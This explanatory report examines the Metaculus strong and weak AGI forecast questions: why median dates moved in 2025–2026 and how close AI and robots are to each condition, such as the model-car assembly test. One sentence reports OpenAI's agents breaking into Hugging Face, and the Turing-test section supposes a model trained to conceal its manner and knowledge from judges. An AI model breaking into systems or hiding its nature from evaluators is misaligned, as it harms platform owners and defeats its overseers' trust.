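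Lapsed probability probably doesn't explain all of this move. If forecasters had spread the first quarter of their probability evenly from 22 February 2025 to 10 October 2026, about 14% of the total would have lapsed by late January 2026. The median would then have moved from April 2030 to July 2032. The remaining sixteen months must come from forecasters changing their minds or new forecasters with later dates.

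For late July 2026, the same calculation gives October 2033. The actual median forecast was nearly three years earlier, so forecasters expected AGI much sooner than the passage of time alone would imply.

The gap also widens as dates pass without the AI arriving and the probability assigned to them lapses. Between the median and the 75% date, each percentage point of the strong forecast covered about 117 days in February 2025, compared with 41 days for the weak forecast in December 2024. If the first ten points of both forecasts lapse, each median moves to the old 55% date. That is about 19 months later on the strong question and 7 months later on the weak one, so the gap grows by about a year even if no forecaster changes their view of robotics.

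### Wiblin's explanation for 2025

In his January episode, Wiblin tries to explain why people in AI pushed back their AGI forecasts during 2025. He uses the strong question's median as a measure of the mood, but his reasons concern AGI in general.

His main reason is that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, had not carried over to other work. Models got much better at logic puzzles but still could not reliably book a flight. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had ruled out one route to very fast progress.

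Another reason was the amount of computing power required. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to extra thinking time. Going from no thinking time to a minute per question was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred. The alternative was more reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this might use computing power a millionth as efficiently as the older method of training models to predict the next word.

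Some older doubts also returned. AI models did not build up skills on the job as a new employee does, and they impressed people in demonstrations more than they changed workplaces. Automating an AI company's programming might speed up its research only modestly, because the rest of the work would become the bottleneck. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, had left out the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. Including it moved the forecast dates one to two years later.

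Wiblin wasn't confident that all this reasoning was right. AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before, and each time they had found something else to scale up.

The lapsed-probability calculation suggests that part of the lengthening needs no technical explanation. A forecast that put a good deal of probability on 2025 was bound to move later once that year had passed without AGI.

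### The reversal in 2026

Wiblin later called that episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded on 3 July, he said opinion had already turned while he was finishing his research. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had convinced many programmers that they could hand whole projects to an AI agent.

Wiblin partly withdrew the argument about cost. An analysis by the research group Redwood Research had found that AI agents continued to cost around 3% as much as a human for the same task, even as the tasks got bigger. The models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them more to do. Wiblin noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark, but he no longer expected thinking time to be a major constraint in the next few years.

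Four other developments moved him towards earlier dates: useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed, AI companies' revenue had grown very quickly, Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its own research, and its large new model Mythos had jumped about three months ahead of the trend. He weighed these against the models' continued trouble with messy, open-ended work. Overall, his expected date for AGI moved about a year earlier, a shift he thought was typical of people who follow the field closely.

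The strong question only loosely matches this account. Its median forecast became fifteen months earlier between late January and 20 March. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks published AGI predictions, found that everyone on its list who updated their forecast between January and April chose an earlier date. But by June the Metaculus median had become six months later, while Wiblin thought the excitement was still growing.

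The large change came between 20 June and late July, when the strong question's median moved 27 months earlier and the weak question's moved almost ten. The cause is unclear. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but the timing alone doesn't show that forecasters were reacting to the break-in. People were paying more attention, since the weak question gained 65 comments in those five weeks, compared with 25 in the previous three months.

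A change of this size doesn't require most forecasters to change their minds, because the newest few dozen forecasts carry about half of the total weight.

Other forecasters made large revisions in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reacted to an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. One of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

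The strong question's median moved only seven months earlier between late July and early December. The two forecasts are hard to compare, however, because the strong question requires an AI to assemble a model car, which an AI researcher doesn't have to do.

### Whether forecasters cited robotics

Wiblin does not include robotics among his reasons for the lengthening in 2025 or for his revision in 2026. His closest example to physical work is a café in Stockholm, where an AI handles the ordering and paperwork and manages two human baristas.

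Metaculus users can add and vote on "key factors", which are short notes on what would change the answer to a question. Longterm Wiki's February 2026 copy of the strong question shows eight of its ten factors. A war between China and Taiwan has the most votes, with 83, followed by strong American regulation with 50 and a funding collapse with 14. The others include reliable AI agents, limits on electricity and chips, and progress in making AI safe, but robots do not appear in any of the eight.

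The list is weak evidence of what forecasters were thinking. Its labels appear to be reversed, since a funding collapse is marked as bringing AGI "earlier" and reliable agents as bringing it "later". On the question about weakly general AI, Metaculus had 22 votes in October 2025 for an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

80,000 Hours argues that, because robots lag behind other AI, the strong question's definition is too strict for anyone who mainly wants to know when AI could do remote jobs or help with science. It doesn't give robotics as a reason for the later dates in 2025.

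Metaculus's forecasts still put superintelligence before the strong question's median date, though the gap has shrunk. This conflict is another hint that some forecasters gave the robot test little weight. In October 2025, the median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence was 32.8 months, which put superintelligence almost three years before the strong question's median. By late July 2026, the wait was 28.1 months and the gap had fallen to ten months.

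## How close machines are to meeting the conditions

Neither question has resolved. Language models have met, or could probably meet, most of the conditions that need only a computer. Nobody has run the strong question's Turing test, and the best robots still fail at assembly tasks far simpler than the model Ferrari.

### Exams, programming and conversation

Language models have met the exam condition of the strong question, which requires a score of 90% on MMLU. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its model R1 scored 90.8% and that OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8%.

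Programming is harder to judge because developers have largely stopped testing new models on APPS. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) highlights scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in research mathematics, computer use and command-line work, but none for APPS. In early 2025 people were still quoting a 22% score for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

Interview-level problems are much easier than the projects that programmers now hand to AI agents, so a current model can probably solve nine in ten of them. Flaws in the benchmark may still prevent a passing score. If more than 300 of its 3,000 interview-level test problems have faulty test cases, even a perfect programmer would score below 90%. For the question to resolve, somebody has to run the old benchmark, or a developer has to state that its model would pass. Either would take little effort, but there is little reason to do it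 while no robot can build the car.

The best-known recent Turing test was much shorter than the one in the criteria. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, gave judges five minutes to chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges were students and paid online participants. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

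The strong question requires a two-hour test, rather than five minutes, with judges who are trying to unmask the machine. That gives a judge time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions, or to ask for help with a chemical weapon and get a polite, lecturing refusal that few people would write. A developer would have to train a model to hide both its usual manner and how much it knows. No one seems to have published a test of that length, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would pass.

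### The weak question's Atari game

The main unmet condition of the weak question is Montezuma's Revenge. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted the other three conditions as met. He said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT.

That count is generous. OpenAI's paper reported that GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande, so a later model must have met that condition. GPT-4 did well enough on SAT mathematics, but the question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and data drawn from much of the internet probably contains more. The passing results also came from three different models, while the question requires one system. A bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the game and the single-system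 rule as the reasons for betting against it.

Specialised programs cleared Montezuma's Revenge years ago, but they needed far more practice than the condition allows. Go-Explore, from Uber's AI laboratory, used billions of frames of play, whereas the condition's limit of a hundred hours is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second.

Few people appear to have tried the Montezuma's Revenge condition with a general model. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes experiments with Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser, and argues that the weak question already seems "resolved in spirit". One tester had Operator play a home-made platform game about as complex as the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Operator corrected its mistakes and tried new strategies, but the tester thought the real game's graphics and controls were far beyond its abilities.

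Newer models learn games much faster. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Those games wait for the player's next move, whereas the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. But an emulator could pause Montezuma's Revenge between frames, and the condition counts hours of play, so a slow model might still qualify if someone set up the test.

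### The closest robot

*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the chip company NVIDIA, comes closest to meeting the assembly condition. Most robot models choose their next movement from the current camera image or a few recent ones, so they lose track of their progress when two stages of a build look alike. RoboTTT has a memory of several minutes because a small part of its network keeps adjusting to what the robot sees and does.

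The researchers gave a pair of robot arms three assembly jobs. The arms finished 9 of 20 attempts at a toy car, which involved screwing on the roof and fitting a tyre, and 13 of 20 attempts at an electronic circuit. The hardest job was Gear Bot, a toy that takes ten stages and about five minutes to assemble. The arms completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. The same base model without the long memory never completed Gear Bot.

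The robot had practised on all of these toys, with five to eight hours of recorded data for each. The assembly condition doesn't forbid practice, but it requires the robot to work from instructions, and for the car and Gear Bot the recordings largely took the place of instructions. The circuits were a better test because the researchers trained the model on 20 layouts and tested it on others made from the same kinds of component. In a separate experiment, a person built an unfamiliar layout once on video, and the robot copied it in 6 of 10 attempts.

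RoboTTT can also recover from some errors. When it missed the roof screw, it raised the arm, realigned and tried again. When a person pulled off the roof or a tyre mid-build, RoboTTT, which had some training on that kind of interference, put the part back in 33 of 40 trials.

Two successes in ten would be enough for the assembly condition, which requires only one. But the Ferrari is a much larger job than Gear Bot, with about 450 parts and more than a hundred stages, compared with ten stages for Gear Bot.

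### Building from a manual

*Manual2Skill* (2025) got a robot to assemble several pieces of IKEA furniture from their manuals. One model turned the manual's pictures into a plan, a second estimated where each part should go, and motion-planning software moved the arms. The planning stage also handled a toy car axle and a model aircraft, but no robot built them. Splitting the work this way works well for furniture, though a strict Metaculus administrator might consider the result a bundle of sub-systems.

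*JARVIS* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could do the whole assembly job. Nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, received Lego manuals and wrote programs to control a simulated arm. The best one averaged 17.39 points out of 100. The scoring was fairly lenient, since models earned completion credit for any brick that ended up within five centimetres of the right place.

Long builds were much harder than short ones. Three of the stronger models averaged 40 points when they had one or two bricks to add to a small structure, but only about 4 when they had six or more to add to a large one. Much of the failure happened in planning, before the arm moved. In a separate planning test, even the best model identified only a quarter of the required steps. The models were also poor at repairing damage. In 25 builds that the researchers disturbed, recovery attempts raised the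 average score by less than half a point.

Most of those models were about a year old, and newer ones may read the manuals better. The simulated arm's task was also easier than a real arm's would be, because the bricks were rigid and nothing needed glue.

### Bricks, screws and nuts

Robots do better when engineers divide the work into steps. In *Prompt-to-Product* (2025), a two-armed robot built every brick design in a comparison test on the first attempt. *WorkBenchMark* (2026) used a hand-structured system to build models from Duplo, the large Lego bricks for small children.

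In *BrickCraft-Duo*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two robot arms to attach single Duplo bricks, with one arm steadying the structure where it might give way. Planning software put the steps in order. A person laid the first brick, and the rest sat on rails, sorted by colour. Most of the longer builds failed at first, so people steered the arms through the steps that went wrong, and the researchers retrained the robot on those corrections.

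Other teams have worked with smaller mechanical parts. *Refinery* (2025) linked trained skills to assemble 3D-printed objects. *ARS* (2026) trained π0.5, a general robot model, to fasten three screws on the back of a washing machine. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026) used cameras and force sensing to fit pegs, gears and nuts, even when the robot had slightly wrong information about where things were.

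| Source | Task on a real robot | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| *WorkBenchMark* | Duplo models at three levels of difficulty | 9, 9 and 7 of 10 |
| Yu and colleagues | Three Duplo models of eight or nine steps | 1 of 15, then 11 of 15 after corrections |
| *Refinery* | Single steps in three multi-part assemblies, without help | about 91% of 160 |
| *ARS* | All three washing machine screws | 168 of 200 |
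| *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* | One peg, gear or nut | 83 of 90, or 75 of 90 with position errors of about 5 mm |

All five systems had been trained or programmed for the kind of part they handled. A robot that can fasten the screws on a washing machine panel after practising on it may still be unable to open a new kit and work out which screw goes where.

The best results with very small parts come from simulation. *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) trained one controller on a standard board of 20 assembly tasks, including a nut for a 4 mm bolt. The controller learned by trial and error, with a reward only for a finished assembly, and reached 98.2% success. It learned some odd techniques, such as tapping one side of a tiny nut until it moved along the thread. Versions trained to fit ten parts in one session, in any order, succeeded 84% of the time. The researchers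 haven't yet tried any of this on a real robot.

### Why a hundred stages are so hard

An 84% success rate over ten parts is about 98.3% per part. At that rate, a robot would get through 450 parts without a failure about once in 2,600 attempts. To have an even chance of doing so, it would need to succeed on 99.85% of parts.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that every failure ends the build. In practice, small errors can make later failures more likely. The robot in *BrickCraft* (2026), a single-arm forerunner of BrickCraft-Duo, tended to fail late in a build, after slightly loose bricks had accumulated. *Brick-Composer* (2026) found that choosing one wrong brick early on could disrupt the steps that followed. But a robot that notices and undoes its mistakes can finish a long build with a much lower success rate per part. RoboTTT's ability to try a screw a second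 or third time is therefore as relevant to the Ferrari as a further gain in precision.

None of these demonstrations involves applying wet decals, scraping chrome off a joint or threading soft tubes around a cockpit, all of which the kit requires. Sorting the kit's 16 types of screw may be less of a problem. In *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a robot sorted loose screws almost perfectly over ten runs, though driving them may be harder.

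The system that builds the car must also pass the exams and the Turing test, which a specialised robot model would struggle to do. A general language model could instead control the arms by writing code. *HexaShell* (2026) describes such an agent trying to screw three nuts onto bolts without a ready-made routine for the job. It fastened two but not the third, which it turned 1,590 degrees clockwise and 1,760 degrees anticlockwise. It then flagged that the bolt might be turning too, and stopped just short of its step limit.

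Assembling the car is probably the condition furthest from being met. The two-hour Turing test might turn out to be just as hard, but for the car there is direct evidence that machines fail at easier tasks.

### Whether AGI needs hands

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours review of AGI forecasts, thinks the strong question's definition is too strict about robots but too lax in other ways. It doesn't test long projects or new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

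The question has no science test, but adding one may make little difference to the date. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said an internal model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society noted that month that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. If it is correct, AI reached a major scientific insight before any robot had built the model car.

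Tests of general intelligence have long included physical skill. The AGI Society's list of proposals includes the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the robot student test, in which a robot attends university. Much human work is physical, and it seems odd to call a system "general" if it can't do any of it. A physical test is also harder to pass by memorising answers from the internet.

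People can also check claims about AGI against a written definition that includes a robot assembly test. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Both claims were wrong by the strong question's definition.

Whether to include the robot assembly test should depend on what the forecast date is for. Someone who wants to know when AI could take over research or office work can ignore the test. A robot test is essential for estimating when machines could do most of the work in the economy, but assembling a model car may be too narrow a task.

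Some forum critics object to the whole list of conditions. They point out that a developer could train one network on exam questions, programming puzzles, conversation and model kits. It would be a single system, and the rules don't forbid training for the tests, but it might be useless at anything else. Defenders reply that a system able to do four such different things would have to be fairly general, and that nobody has built a narrow system that can do them all.

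Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that the critics are right, but the market is tiny and its creator will decide the answer. The creator's rough standard is whether the system that meets Metaculus's conditions could, given enough resources, do things like run a company or develop new medicines.

Removing the robot test would strengthen the complaint that the conditions are too lax, because assembling the model car is the only one of the four conditions that resembles a long project, in which early mistakes cause trouble much later.

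### The dishwasher bet

Matthew Barnett, who opened the strong question, also helped write a different robot test. In 2022 he and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet to people who expected AGI soon. The milestones included exam scores, competition programming and a billion-dollar training run. Another was a robot that could reliably wash dishes, unload a dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet. It had to do this without breaking anything and in no more than 120% of the average human time.

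One commenter who worked with robots thought the speed limit would prevent machines from passing the assembly test even by 2030. The same person ruled out a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu conceded that December. No robot had met the dishwashing standard, and none appears to have met it since. That standard is stricter about speed and reliability than the assembly condition, but dishes are much easier to handle than the parts in the assembly test.
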